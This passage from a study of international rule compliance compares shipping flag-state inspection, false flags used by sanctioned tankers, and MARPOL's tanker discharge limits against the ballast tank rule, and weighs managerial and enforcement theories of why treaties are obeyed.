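The White List is less exclusive than it sounds, because the yardstick is well above the average detention rate of about 4%. If the Paris MoU used 4% as the yardstick and kept the rest of the formula, the Marshall Islands would stay on the White List, Liberia would fall to the Grey List and Panama would be on the Black List. The Paris MoU plans to introduce a new method in July 2027.

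Classification societies vary even more than flags. In 2025, inspectors checked 53,064 certificates from DNV, one of the largest societies, and held it responsible for 10 serious faults. They checked only 742 certificates from the societies that the Paris MoU groups as "Other", and held those societies responsible for 70. A flag state that lets owners choose such a society can know very little about its ships even when all their certificates are in order.

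### Why some open registries improved

DeSombre (2006) argues in *Flagging standards* that exclusion can offset the advantage of low standards. States, international organisations and private groups can shut low-standard ships out of places and markets that owners value. If so, competition for owners need not always drive standards down, and the largest open registries need not have the worst ships. The book's chapter titles include the phrases "racing to the middle", posed as a question about flags, and "the power of clubs", meaning groups that can deny outsiders the benefits members get.

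The rankings largely fit DeSombre's explanation. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run open registries, as do Palau, the Comoros and Vanuatu, which are all on the Black List, so an open registry does not by itself lead to neglect. The three large registries sell to owners whose ships call regularly at European, American and Japanese ports, where a bad record is expensive. An owner whose old cargo ship trades mostly elsewhere has less reason to pay for a better flag.

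The difference may have other causes. A registry with thousands of ships can afford experienced staff, so capacity probably matters as well as incentives. Large shipping companies with modern ships may also choose the large registries for their tax rules and service, which would improve those registries' records without any effort by the flag state. And when a strict registry expels a bad ship, the registry's score improves, but the ship may move to another flag.

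### False flags and the fleet that carries sanctioned oil

Such expulsions became common after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Western sanctions made it harder for Russia to export oil on ordinary tankers, so it came to rely on a "shadow fleet" of old ships with obscure owners. Iran already used such ships. In July 2026 the British government estimated that Russia's shadow fleet had more than 700 ships and carried three quarters of the country's sanctioned oil (Cook, 2026, *EU Sends Warning To Russia As It Boards ‘Shadow Fleet’ Tanker*).

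Panama and other cooperative registries removed hundreds of sanctioned ships, according to *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. Many moved to smaller registries, and the use of false flags rose sharply. A ship flies a false flag if it claims to be registered in a country where it is not. Some ships keep flying a flag after the registry has removed them, and others use forged papers bought from a website posing as a national registry. In 2025 someone was promoting a registry for Matthew Island, an uninhabited volcanic island in the Pacific.

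IMO's list of falsely flagged ships grew from 470 at the end of 2025 to 529 in April 2026. By early December the list had reached 587, according to Schuler's *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (2026). The data firm Windward, which does its own count, found 613 in the third quarter of 2026, 39% more than in January, according to Ship & Bunker's *Q3 Was the Most Dangerous Quarter for Global Shipping* (2026). Of the 529 ships on IMO's list in April, 356 had no classification society, according to Chambers's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags*. Neither a real flag state nor a private surveyor was checking that those 356 ships were fit to sail.

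The increase probably exaggerates how fast the practice is spreading. IMO marks a ship as falsely flagged when the country concerned confirms that the ship is not on its register, so the list will also grow if governments check more carefully. The mark stays until the ship gets a new registration, so old cases can accumulate. Windward tracked 275 tankers using fraudulent registries in the second quarter, slightly fewer than the 290 in the first, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026). About 90% of tankers that use such registries are under Western sanctions. Iran's trade accounts for much of the total. Windward estimated that about 430 tankers were carrying Iranian oil and that 62% of them, or roughly 270, had false flags.

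IMO has worked on the problem since 2017, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo complained that about 73 ships were using its flag without permission. It set up a database of genuine registries and their contacts so that port officials and insurers can check a ship's papers. In April 2026 its Legal Committee approved guidelines on registration. They advise flag states to find out who really owns a ship, check it against sanctions lists, confirm that its previous registry has deleted it, and supervise the private companies that run many registries. Although the guidelines are voluntary, LISCR records that governments did not fully agree on the references to national sanctions or parts of the ownership checks.

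Liberia was among the countries pressing for stricter checks. It had reason to, because a large registry on the White List loses business to forgers and has a reputation to protect. A government that sells its flag to ships that no other registry will take has an interest in weaker checks, and it can ignore the guidelines.

### Ships that avoid the inspecting ports

A port state's power over a foreign ship depends on the ship needing its port. A shadow tanker can load in Russia, sail through the Baltic and the English Channel, and unload in India or China without stopping at a port in the Paris MoU region. It has a general right to pass peacefully through other countries' coastal waters, and inspectors cannot detain a ship that doesn't enter port. The Paris MoU acknowledges that such ships fall outside its inspection system, although they pass close to its members' coasts.

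The published detention rates therefore leave out many of the ships that worry coastal states most. In 2025 inspectors in the Paris region detained oil tankers in only 2.7% of inspections, compared with 6.8% for general cargo ships. The low rate suggests that tankers calling at European ports are in fairly good condition, but it is little evidence about the tankers that stay away.

China and India belong to their own regional inspection agreements, so the tankers do not escape port state control entirely. But inspections keep unsafe ships out only if governments are willing to turn them away. Both countries want the oil, which often sells at a discount, and a spill on the way would mainly harm others.

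European governments have started to board ships at sea instead. A ship with a false flag is stateless, and Article 110 of the law of the sea convention lets a warship board a ship on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is stateless. On 13 November 2026 an EU naval mission boarded the tanker *Midag* in the Mediterranean and confirmed that its flag was false, but let it continue. In The Insider's *EU naval mission targeting Russia’s “shadow fleet” has no port* (2026), a maritime expert said the mission had no port to take detained tankers to. On 1 December another EU mission found the *Soufia 1* stateless but released it, according to gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026). Three days later, 17 states, Ukraine and the EU promised to increase boardings and inspections, as EU Insider's *Europe Agrees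 to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers* reported.

Boarding seems to have reduced the use of false flags where it led to detention. European and British authorities boarded and detained 13 tankers in the first half of 2026. The number of Russian shadow ships with false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June, according to a think tank's report covered in The Maritime Executive's *CREA*. Some of the owners registered their ships under a real flag instead. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 ships joined Russia's own register, 93 of them already under sanctions. Windward later counted 84 shadow tankers that Russia had added in one quarter, according to MarineLink's *Windward Intelligence Report* (2026).

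A ship that is properly on the Russian register is no longer stateless, so foreign navies can no longer board it on that ground. The tanker *Boracay*, which France detained in September 2025, was back at sea by January with a new name and a Russian flag. Russia now has a legal duty to keep the ship safe but needs it to keep carrying oil. The gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz*, which had also joined the Russian register, suffered an explosion in the Mediterranean in March 2026 while carrying 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas. Russia did not organise a salvage, and Libya, Malta and Italy had to deal with the damaged ship.

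## Oil tankers: a costly rule that almost every owner obeyed

MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, required new large tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks that never hold oil. The tanks cost about $5 million per ship and earned the owner nothing, yet almost every owner fitted them. MARPOL also limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Tankers routinely discharged more than that, even though staying within the limit could save money, so cost alone doesn't explain compliance. Port inspections help explain why owners fitted the tanks. In the 1980s, few owners could afford to stay away from the ports that would inspect their ships, whereas a tanker carrying sanctioned oil can avoid them.

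### Why tankers dumped oil on purpose

A tanker that has delivered its cargo floats too high to sail safely, so it takes on seawater as ballast, often a fifth to a half of the weight it can carry. Until the 1950s, crews pumped this water into some of the empty cargo tanks and washed out the others with more seawater. The water mixed with oil left on the tank walls, and the captain discharged the mixture before reaching the next loading port.

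About 0.4% of a tanker's cargo stayed behind in its tanks, according to political scientist Ronald Mitchell's case study *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995). That was 400 tons per voyage for an average tanker and at least a million tons a year for the whole fleet. Discharging this residue put about twice as much oil into the sea as accidents did.

Dumping the mixture was the cheapest way to get rid of it, but it harmed seabirds and polluted beaches that might be hundreds of miles away. Countries with large fleets had little interest in stopping the practice, and the countries whose beaches were polluted could do little to control foreign ships.

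A 1954 treaty banned tankers from releasing oily waste within 50 nautical miles of a coast but left them largely free to do so elsewhere. Szepes explains in *MARPOL 73/78* that the treaty also left punishment to the flag state, which was usually reluctant to prosecute. In the 1960s, oil companies led by Shell promoted a method called "load on top", partly to head off stricter regulation. The crew lets the oil float to the surface of the dirty water, drains the cleaner water below and loads the next cargo on top of what remains. The method saves oil, but it takes time and care, and nobody outside the ship can easily see how well the crew has done it.

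### Two rules for the same ships

States adopted MARPOL in 1973, revised it in February 1978 and brought it into force in October 1983. It sets three limits on what a tanker may discharge. Within 50 miles of a coast and in specially protected areas, the discharged water must leave no visible trace of oil. Elsewhere, a tanker may release no more than 60 litres of oil per mile. Over a whole ballast voyage, it may release oil equal to no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity.

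Under the last limit, a tanker that carries 100,000 tons must discharge less than 7 tons, compared with the 400 tons that would otherwise cling to its tanks. Mitchell notes that the limits would have ended almost all oil pollution from tankers if every ship had obeyed. Oil companies supported the limits, and industry preferred them to compulsory equipment because they cost less.

MARPOL's equipment rule covers two technologies. Segregated ballast tanks hold only ballast water, so it never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with some of the cargo instead of seawater, which leaves less residue. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one of the two, those built between 1980 and 1982 needed segregated tanks, and those built later needed both.

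The two technologies placed very different burdens on owners. Barker and Allsop report in *Crude Oil Washing Implementation and Operating Procedures* that crude oil washing became standard on the largest tankers at BP's shipping company because it cut the time crews spent washing with water. It also did not reduce the ship's carrying capacity. Owners of older tankers therefore had a fairly attractive way to comply, so their compliance is weak evidence that a costly rule can work.

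Segregated tanks are a much better test. Besides the $5 million, they added $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful operation under the discharge limits could save $17,000 per voyage in oil. Over 20 years at 10 voyages a year, ignoring interest, a tanker's segregated tanks would cost $5.3 million, while careful operation could save $3.4 million.

In *Regime Design Matters* (1994), Mitchell found that tankers' average discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit, while nearly all tankers complied with the equipment rule. Both rules covered the same countries in the same period, so differences between industries or governments cannot explain the gap in compliance.

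| | Discharge limits | Segregated ballast tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost or saving | Could save $17,000 per voyage | $5 million per ship, plus $1,500 per voyage |
| When someone must choose to comply | On every voyage | Once, when ordering the ship |
| Where a violation is visible | Mostly at sea | In any port |
| Main penalty | A fine, if a court convicts | Detention, at about $20,000 a day |
| Result | Average discharges 3 to 30 times the limit | Nearly complete compliance |

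One likely reason a crew would throw away $17,000 worth of oil is that the oil often belonged to someone else. Many tankers carried cargo for oil companies, which gained from any oil the ship saved, while the independent shipowner paid for the extra time and work. Mitchell notes that oil companies especially liked the 1/15,000 limit because it forced independent owners to conserve oil. A rule can therefore save money overall and still be costly to the people who have to carry it out.

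Tankers could break the limit and still keep much of their leftover oil on board. If the limit is taken as 1/15,000 of cargo capacity, average discharges of three to thirty times the legal amount mean that a tanker carrying 100,000 tons would have discharged 20 to 200 of the 400 tons left in its tanks. Even at the upper end, it would have kept half. The discharge limits may therefore have reduced pollution even while most ships broke them, though some crews would have saved oil without any treaty.

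### Why discharges were hard to punish

Aircraft and naval patrols look for illegal discharges, but a tanker spends most of its voyage far from either. A patrol that finds a slick must still link it to a ship. Outside the coastal zone, it must also show that the ship released more than 60 litres per mile, and only the flag state can prosecute, though it has as little to gain from a conviction as from strict inspection.

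Inspectors could check the limit for a whole voyage without aircraft, because a tanker that arrives at a loading port with clean tanks has almost certainly dumped its residue. But those inspectors worked for oil-exporting states. Delaying tankers to check their tanks would have slowed those states' own sales, and the dumped oil may have washed up on another country's beaches.

Suppose dumping saves an owner $5,000 in time and work, and the fine is $20,000. If patrols and courts catch and convict one offender in 100, the expected fine is $200 per voyage. The fine would have to rise to $500,000, or the chance of conviction to 25%, to cancel the gain.

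### How the equipment rule took hold

The main decision about segregated ballast tanks comes before the ship is built. An owner who wants to leave them out needs a shipyard to build a vessel that breaks the rules, a classification society to approve it and an insurer to cover it. Each has its own reasons to refuse, since the ship could be hard to insure, trade or resell. All three were already checking new ships for other purposes, so governments did not have to create a new inspection service.

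The flag state, or a classification society acting for it, then issues an International Oil Pollution Prevention Certificate, with a supplement that lists the ship's equipment. Port inspectors start with these papers, according to RISK4SEA's *PSC Guidelines for MARPOL Annex I*, and can also look at the tanks and pipes. A missing ballast tank is obvious to inspectors at every port the ship visits.

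A port state can detain a ship that lacks the equipment without waiting for a conviction. The owner would lose about $20,000 a day, or $600,000 in a month. Detention would have to last 250 days to match the $5 million cost of segregated tanks, but it does not have to last that long to deter owners. If a ship cannot return to normal trade until it meets the standard, its owner has only delayed paying for the equipment and has lost money during the detention as well.

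American ports gave owners another reason to obtain the required documents. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 1-81* (1981) encouraged owners of foreign tankers to get approval and documents from their flag states. Owners who sought the Coast Guard's approval instead risked delays in American ports during inspections. Even an owner who preferred a lax flag state now needed one whose certificate American officials would accept.

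Mitchell attributes the equipment rule's success to its visibility, its credible penalties, its use of existing inspection systems and its ability to prevent violations instead of only deterring them. We cannot tell from this case how much each of these mattered, because they were all present at once. In a later article, *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (2006), Mitchell describes this as a common difficulty with studies of a single agreement.

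Prevention does seem to have had one lasting advantage, since ships keep their ballast tanks after they leave ordinary trade. Many of the old tankers now carrying sanctioned oil were built for that trade, and their owners at the time needed access to ports that checked for the equipment. Their present owners can neglect maintenance or buy a false certificate, but they have no reason to pay a shipyard to remove the ballast tanks.

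### When enough ports require the equipment

An owner could still try to avoid the rule by trading only between ports that did not enforce it, but whether this was profitable depended on how many such ports were left. The economist Scott Barrett, whose model of treaties showed why punishment is difficult among many states, argues that the right technology standard can change their incentives. Once enough ports require the equipment, fitting it becomes each owner's best choice, even if the owner cares nothing about pollution.

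Mitchell's figures allow a rough estimate of that point. For a tanker making 10 voyages a year for 20 years, segregated tanks cost $265,000 a year before interest. Suppose access to every port is worth $1 million a year to an owner, and a ship without the tanks loses that income in proportion to the share of its trade closed to it.

| Share of trade closed to a ship without the tanks | Income lost per year | Does fitting the tanks pay? |
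|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | No |
| 25% | $250,000 | No |
| 30% | $300,000 | Yes |
| 60% | $600,000 | Yes |

The turning point is about 27%. If the owner borrows the $5 million at 8% interest, the yearly cost is about $524,000 and the turning point rises to 52%. The turning point might be lower in practice, because ships without the tanks would compete for the same cargoes at the remaining ports, and a buyer would pay less for a ship that could enter so few ports.

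The cost to a port state of enforcing the rule also depends on how many tankers comply. If few tankers have the equipment, a country that turns the rest away will pay more to import oil. Once most of the fleet has it, the country can exclude the remaining ships at little cost. As more ports enforce the rule, owners have more reason to comply, and their compliance makes enforcement cheaper for other ports.

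Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, use MARPOL's tanker standard as a real example of such a "tipping game". In their model, each party that complies pays *c* and brings a benefit *b* to itself and to every other party that complies. A party that does not comply gets only α from each one that does. Let *d* be the extra cost of using a technology standard instead of the most efficient method. Complying pays if the number of others who comply is greater than

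(*c* + *d* − *b*)/(*b* − α).

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, α equals *b*, so a party's choice stays the same however many others comply. The standard works by making α smaller than *b*, because a tanker owner without the equipment still enjoys a cleaner sea but loses access to ports.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea on groups of five people, with *b* = 2, *c* = 5 and α = 0. The groups voted four times on whether to play a prisoner's dilemma or a tipping game, and played five rounds after each vote. When the tipping game had no extra cost, a player gained by contributing if at least two others did, and all the groups soon settled on the tipping game. When it had an extra cost of 2, a player gained by contributing only if at least three others did. Full cooperation was then worth 8 to each player in the tipping game, compared with 10 in the prisoner's dilemma.

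That difference misled many of the players. In the first vote on the costlier version, 86 of 100 chose the prisoner's dilemma, and 11 of the 20 groups still chose it in the last vote. Yet the groups that voted for the tipping game contributed fully and earned more. One player recommended playing the prisoner's dilemma with people you know and trust, and the tipping game with people you don't.

The shipping states made a similar choice when they preferred discharge limits to equipment. The limits would have meant cleaner seas at lower cost, but only if crews obeyed them when nobody was watching. The experiment was much simpler than a treaty negotiation, since all five players had the same payoffs and could see what the others did. It also showed that a tipping game can fail. When the researchers made 20 other groups play the costlier version once without voting on it, five groups failed to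 coordinate, and none of those five chose it later.

In *Getting to Zero*, Barrett (2022) proposes a treaty design that reduces this risk. States first decide whether to join. Members then decide together whether to adopt the technology, and outsiders follow if enough members have switched. MARPOL had a rougher safeguard. It could not take effect until at least 15 states with half of the world's merchant tonnage had ratified it, so no state was bound while most of the fleet remained outside.

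For an individual owner, the equipment rule came to work much like a coordination standard, because leaving out the ballast tanks meant losing business. But unlike radio phrases, which are useful in themselves when everyone shares them, one tanker's ballast tanks work no better when other tankers have them too. If ports stopped checking, an owner ordering a new ship could save $5 million by leaving out the tanks.

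### The American threat behind the agreement

Somebody had to start this process while most tankers still lacked the equipment. Britain led the early campaign against oil pollution, but it was only moderately committed and had limited power over other states. The United States later took over with much stronger demands and far more influence, according to Mitchell's *Intentional Oil Pollution* (1993). Because it was a very large oil importer, it could close off a valuable share of the trade by itself.

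In 1978 the American government wanted tankers to have double hulls, which put a second layer of steel between the cargo and the sea. Most shipping states thought even segregated ballast tanks were a needless expense. They accepted the equipment rule largely to avoid the more expensive American proposal. The U.S. Coast Guard also studied the effects of requiring segregated ballast tanks on large new foreign tankers that used American ports, so other governments had reason to think the United States might act alone.

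This makes the depth of the rule harder to judge. At $5 million per ship, it was a large demand compared with having no rule, but a concession compared with double hulls or separate American requirements. Many owners would have needed the equipment for voyages to the United States even without an international agreement. The treaty's contribution was to extend a single standard to the rest of the fleet, with certificates every port could recognise.

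The case therefore does not show that states will readily agree to costly rules if the equipment is easy to inspect. It fits the argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. The compromise left out double hulls, but MARPOL later required them on new tankers ordered after 6 July 1993, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database, and on existing ships over a longer period.

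### How much oil still reaches the sea

Equipment inspections don't measure how much oil a ship discharges. Segregated tanks keep ballast water clean without any effort by the crew, but someone still has to wash the cargo tanks and dispose of the oily water. Almost every owner could therefore obey the equipment rule while a good deal of illegal dumping continued.

Szepes gives estimates of 2 million tons of oil discharged from ships in the late 1980s and 450,000 tons in 2007, a drop of 78%, and credits MARPOL for the decline. The equipment rule probably accounts for a substantial share of it, because the rule's effect grew as new tankers replaced old ones. But the estimates cover more than ballast and tank washing, and double hulls and safer navigation also reduced spills from accidents. Estimates made two decades apart may also use different methods.

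Part of the improvement came earlier and had less to do with the treaty. Tankers were already using load on top before MARPOL. Oil prices rose sharply in 1973–74 and 1979–80, which made the residue in a tanker's tanks worth much more and would have encouraged crude oil washing even without a rule. Less oil also travelled by sea in the early 1980s. Higher prices do much less to explain why owners adopted segregated tanks, which cost more to use than careful operation and saved the owner nothing.

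More recent cases of illegal dumping often involve the engine room, where fuel and lubricating oil leak into the water at the bottom of the ship. This happens on all large ships, including those that carry no oil as cargo. MARPOL requires ships to have equipment that filters this water before discharge, but the crew has to run and maintain it. The crew can bypass it with a length of pipe, which seafarers call a "magic pipe", and write false entries in the ship's oil record book. An inspector may then find approved equipment and tidy records on a ship that is dumping oil.

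The Standard Club (2009), a ship insurer, warned its members that American investigators were good at spotting false records and that crew members lied badly under close questioning. It added that large rewards under American law often led crew members to inform. Such rewards can give the authorities a witness to discharges that no patrol saw, but only if someone on board is willing to talk.

In December 2016 the cruise company Princess agreed to plead guilty in the United States and pay $40 million over illegal dumping and attempts to cover it up. One of its ships had used a magic pipe to discharge oily waste off the coast of England in 2013. The investigation began after a newly hired engineer reported the pipe to the British authorities.

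## What separates the rules that were followed from those that were not

Tanker owners fitted ballast tanks that cost $5 million a ship, while governments neglected duties that would have cost them far less. The next table compares nine rules from the five cases.

| Rule | Who pays | Who benefits | Is a breach visible? | Can anyone refuse access? | Capacity needed | How well followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
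| Standard radio phrases | Every state, a little | Everyone on the frequency | Yes, within seconds | No | Low | Mostly, with persistent lapses |
| English test | States where English is not the main language | Their own crews and others in the same airspace | Partly, since a weak test can hide poor English | Yes, but states waived this power | High (teachers, examiners) | Slowly and unevenly |
| Avoiding accidental radio interference | Each operator, a little | Both neighbours | Usually | Only to the ITU register | Moderate | Mostly |
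| Not jamming on purpose | States that rely on jamming | Aircraft, ships and audiences abroad | Usually | No | Almost none | Not by states that rely on jamming |
| Reporting outbreaks | The reporting country | Every country | Often not at first | No | High (laboratories, staff) | Often late |
| Limiting border restrictions | The country that stays open | Countries that report | Yes | No | Low | Poorly in major outbreaks |
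| Inspecting ships on the register | The flag state and its shipowners | Mostly foreign crews and coasts | Yes, in ports that inspect | Yes, if the ship needs those ports | Moderate to high | Well by some flags, badly by others |
| Tanker discharge limits | Crews and independent shipowners | Coasts, and the oil's owners | Rarely | Rarely | Low | Badly |
| Segregated ballast tanks | Shipowners | Coasts | Yes, in any port | Yes | Low for most states | Almost completely |

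The industry obeyed the more expensive of the two tanker rules, so cost alone does not explain which rules were followed. Low cost seems to be enough to secure compliance only when breaking the rule also hurts the party that breaks it. This is true of the rules on using standard phrases and avoiding accidental interference, which have mostly been followed with almost no enforcement.

Being able to see violations helps only if somebody is willing to act on them. The rules on reporting outbreaks promptly and on illegal discharges both have poor compliance records, and parties can easily hide violations of either. But governments also close borders and jam signals in breach of the rules, even though anyone can see a closed border and neighbours can usually trace a jammer.

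The ballast tank requirement is the only costly rule in the table with nearly complete compliance. Inspectors could see a breach in any port, and ports could turn the ship away. Flag states face the same pressure, but only for ships that need to enter strict ports, and their record is correspondingly mixed. For the English test, states had the legal power to refuse access but agreed not to use it.

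One clear success is weak evidence, and the ballast tank rule also differs from the other costly rules in who paid. Private shipowners paid for the tanks, so a government could adopt the rule without spending much of its own money, whereas governments often have to pay for laboratories and ship inspectors themselves. Nine rules are too few to show how much of the difference in compliance comes from who pays and how much from the power of ports.

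### What the compliance figures measure

The last column of the table is a judgement, because the bodies that publish figures measure different things. In *Compliance with International Agreements*, Simmons (1998) distinguishes compliance from implementation, which is the domestic rules a state adopts to comply, and from effectiveness, which is whether the problem gets smaller. ICAO's audit questions on language mostly measure implementation, since they cover whether a state has a proper testing system. The count of states that meet the English requirement measures self-reported compliance. Estimates of how much oil reaches the sea measure effectiveness.

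The average ICAO audit score is about 69%, while about 96% of ship inspections in the Paris region end without a detention. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that shipping follows its rules better than aviation. Auditors check whether a state does its job properly, while a detention means that a ship was unfit to sail. The inspectors also see only the ships that come to their ports.

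The main tool for monitoring the health regulations is a report in which each state scores itself. According to *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, critics routinely challenge these reports as unreliable and open to manipulation. WHO also offers outside evaluations, but they are voluntary.

For many rules, nobody can say what a compliance rate would be a percentage of. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, ask how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Similarly, nobody knows how many outbreaks governments have kept quiet about. Simmons notes that a rate is easier to calculate for rulings by courts and trade panels. But governments willing to make concessions are more likely to accept a ruling in the first place, so this rate will probably overstate compliance in general.

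Full compliance can also achieve very little. Chayes and Chayes point out that members of the international whaling convention kept within their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### Capacity or will

Chayes and Chayes, both lawyers, argue that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They assume this because they think nobody can measure the general level of compliance, but they give reasons why it is plausible. Officials don't have time to keep weighing the advantages and disadvantages of every treaty, so they follow the rules by default. States are bound only by treaties they accept, and long negotiations help fit a treaty to their interests. Governments also take great care over the wording, which suggests they expect it to constrain them.

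Chayes and Chayes explain most apparent breaches in three ways. First, treaty language can be ambiguous. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) banned import quotas, so the Nixon administration had Japanese steelmakers "volunteer" to limit their sales to the United States, and lawyers could argue over whether that broke the rule. Second, states can lack the capacity to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and most of the rest were developing countries that needed technical help. Third, large economic and social changes take time, so a state that looks non-compliant may be on its way to complying.

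A treaty does not need perfect obedience either. Chayes and Chayes compare it to a speed limit on an American highway, where drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and the police mostly leave them alone. The aim is to keep violations at a level the parties can accept. Critics call this approach the "managerial school" because Chayes and Chayes would manage breaches with advice, money, better information and talks, and see little use for penalties.

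The English test fits this account well. Some governments had too few teachers, and ICAO gave states more time and asked for plans, much as the managerial school would recommend. The number of states reporting compliance nearly doubled. But a shortage of teachers does not explain why governments accept certificates from weak tests.

Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, objects that capacity is partly a choice. Governments decide how much to spend on inspectors, and officials decide how hard to work to carry out a treaty. Negotiators often leave a clause vague because they could not agree on a clear one, so further talks may not clarify it. Aid can weaken the incentive to comply if governments learn that noncompliance brings money.

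Rules that require only restraint help show whether states break rules because they cannot comply or because they choose not to. Chayes and Chayes themselves note that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Governments can also refrain from jamming their neighbours' satellite signals, and Russia has defended its jamming instead of claiming it could not stop. Chayes and Chayes accept that states sometimes break rules deliberately. One of their examples is a Soviet radar built some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although a missile treaty required such radars to be on the edge of the country. They consider such cases rare, but two of the nine rules in the table, on jamming and border restrictions, required little capacity and still failed when governments had strong reasons to break them.

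Outbreak reporting depends on both a state's capacity to report and its willingness. The field epidemiologists surveyed by Talwar and colleagues described staff shortages and pressure not to report. The meningitis study is better evidence about willingness. More countries reported cases once a report could bring vaccine, which suggests that weak laboratories were not the main obstacle.

The tanker rules are the hardest for the managerial school to explain. The discharge limits were precise, and many crews already had a method for reducing discharges, so neither ambiguity nor weak capacity explains why tankers exceeded them. In a separate article on oil pollution, Mitchell (1994) writes that the successful rules "coerced compliance by preventing most violations". The word "coerced" fits a theory of enforcement, but much of the prevention happened before a ship sailed, when shipyards, surveyors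 and insurers refused to take part in a breach, which is not quite persuasion or punishment.

### Promises that ask for little

Downs and colleagues accept that states comply with most treaties and that penalties are rare, but they deny that this shows penalties are unnecessary. They explain why with a story about school music. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed the orchestras in her district, which now rehearse 75% less. She attends 15 concerts there and 15 in a district that made no cuts, and hears few mistakes in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

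Governments choose which treaties to make. If they avoid promises they would be tempted to break, compliance will be high and penalties rare, whether or not penalties work. The treaties we can observe are therefore not a fair sample of the treaties states could have made. To correct for this selection problem, researchers need to compare treaties of similar depth, meaning treaties that require states to change their behavior by similar amounts.

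Downs and colleagues illustrate the link between depth and enforcement with a model of two states that would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same percentage. A state that cheats keeps its access to the other's market while protecting its own producers. The other state then abandons the treaty for a fixed number of periods before cooperation resumes.

A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs only two periods of punishment to deter cheating. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent punishment can sustain a cut of at most 37.19%.

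The ceiling exists because future losses count for less than present gains. Let *T* be what the treaty is worth to a state in each period, *G* the extra gain from cheating once, and δ the discount factor, which is 0.95 in the model. A punishment of *n* periods deters cheating if

*G*/*T* ≤ δ + δ² + … + δⁿ.

| Length of punishment | Largest gain from cheating it can deter, as a multiple of the treaty's value per period |
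|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.95 |
| 2 periods | 1.85 |
| 5 periods | 4.30 |
| 20 periods | 12.19 |
| Forever | 19 |

The threat of ending the treaty therefore can't deter cheating that gains a state more than 19 times what the treaty is worth in one period. The 37.19% figure depends on the payoffs chosen for the example, so it isn't a prediction about real tariffs. The ceiling also assumes that the only penalty is losing the treaty's own benefits. If a state that cheats on one agreement also loses access to ports or loans, a deeper agreement can hold.

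Many famous agreements are shallow. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 required the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce their launchers and bombers, but it let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. In trade, enforcement became stronger as commitments became deeper. Under GATT, the losing side could veto a ruling, and members used authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose procedures made retaliation automatic unless the offender stopped the violation or provided compensation.

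Downs later reported a broader test, done with two colleagues, of 50 environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Of these, 35 had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, 5 were too vague to classify, and 10 provided for specific sanctions, fines or enforcement in domestic courts or agencies. The researchers scored each agreement for depth and for enforcement. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

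The correlation is strong but hard to interpret. The researchers scored depth by how much states' behaviour had changed since they signed, a measure Downs calls "admittedly crude". It counts changes that might have happened without the treaty. It also reflects what a treaty achieved rather than what it demanded, so if enforcement makes treaties more successful, the scores for depth and enforcement would rise together even if governments had never attached stronger penalties to more ambitious promises. The sample leaves out agreements that the United States did not sign, and the data come from a 1997 conference paper. The result supports the view that depth and enforcement go together in environmental agreements, but does not show which causes the other.

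Downs acknowledges part of this difficulty. The cleanest test would compare deep agreements that have penalties with equally deep ones that don't, but if the theory is right, governments will have made few deep agreements without penalties. Counting punishments would not help either, because a penalty that deters everyone is never used. For example, ports that rarely detained tankers for lacking ballast tanks may have done so because the threat of detention was very effective.

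Chayes and Chayes, by contrast, argue that shallow treaties can be a first step. The ozone convention of 1985 required little beyond cooperation on research. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol called for a 50% cut in the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out completely. Downs replies that chemical companies had developed substitutes by then, which gave them a reason to lobby for the treaty. Among the 50 agreements, Downs and his colleagues also compared 14 that began with broad membership and soft duties to 7 that began with fewer members and stronger enforcement. The typical small agreement achieved more, and membership in this group grew by an average of 308%. Nearly a third of the broad agreements seem to have achieved nothing. With only seven small agreements, though, a few unusual cases could account for much of the difference.

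The English test does not fit the claim that states promise only what they would have done anyway. It required a great deal of most of the world, and most states missed the deadline. One reason for the mismatch may be that ICAO standards, unlike treaties, apply by default, so a government can take on a demanding obligation without deciding to. This result does fit the other half of the theory, which predicts poor compliance when a deep rule has no credible penalty. The theory does less to explain why many states later complied although no one was threatening them.

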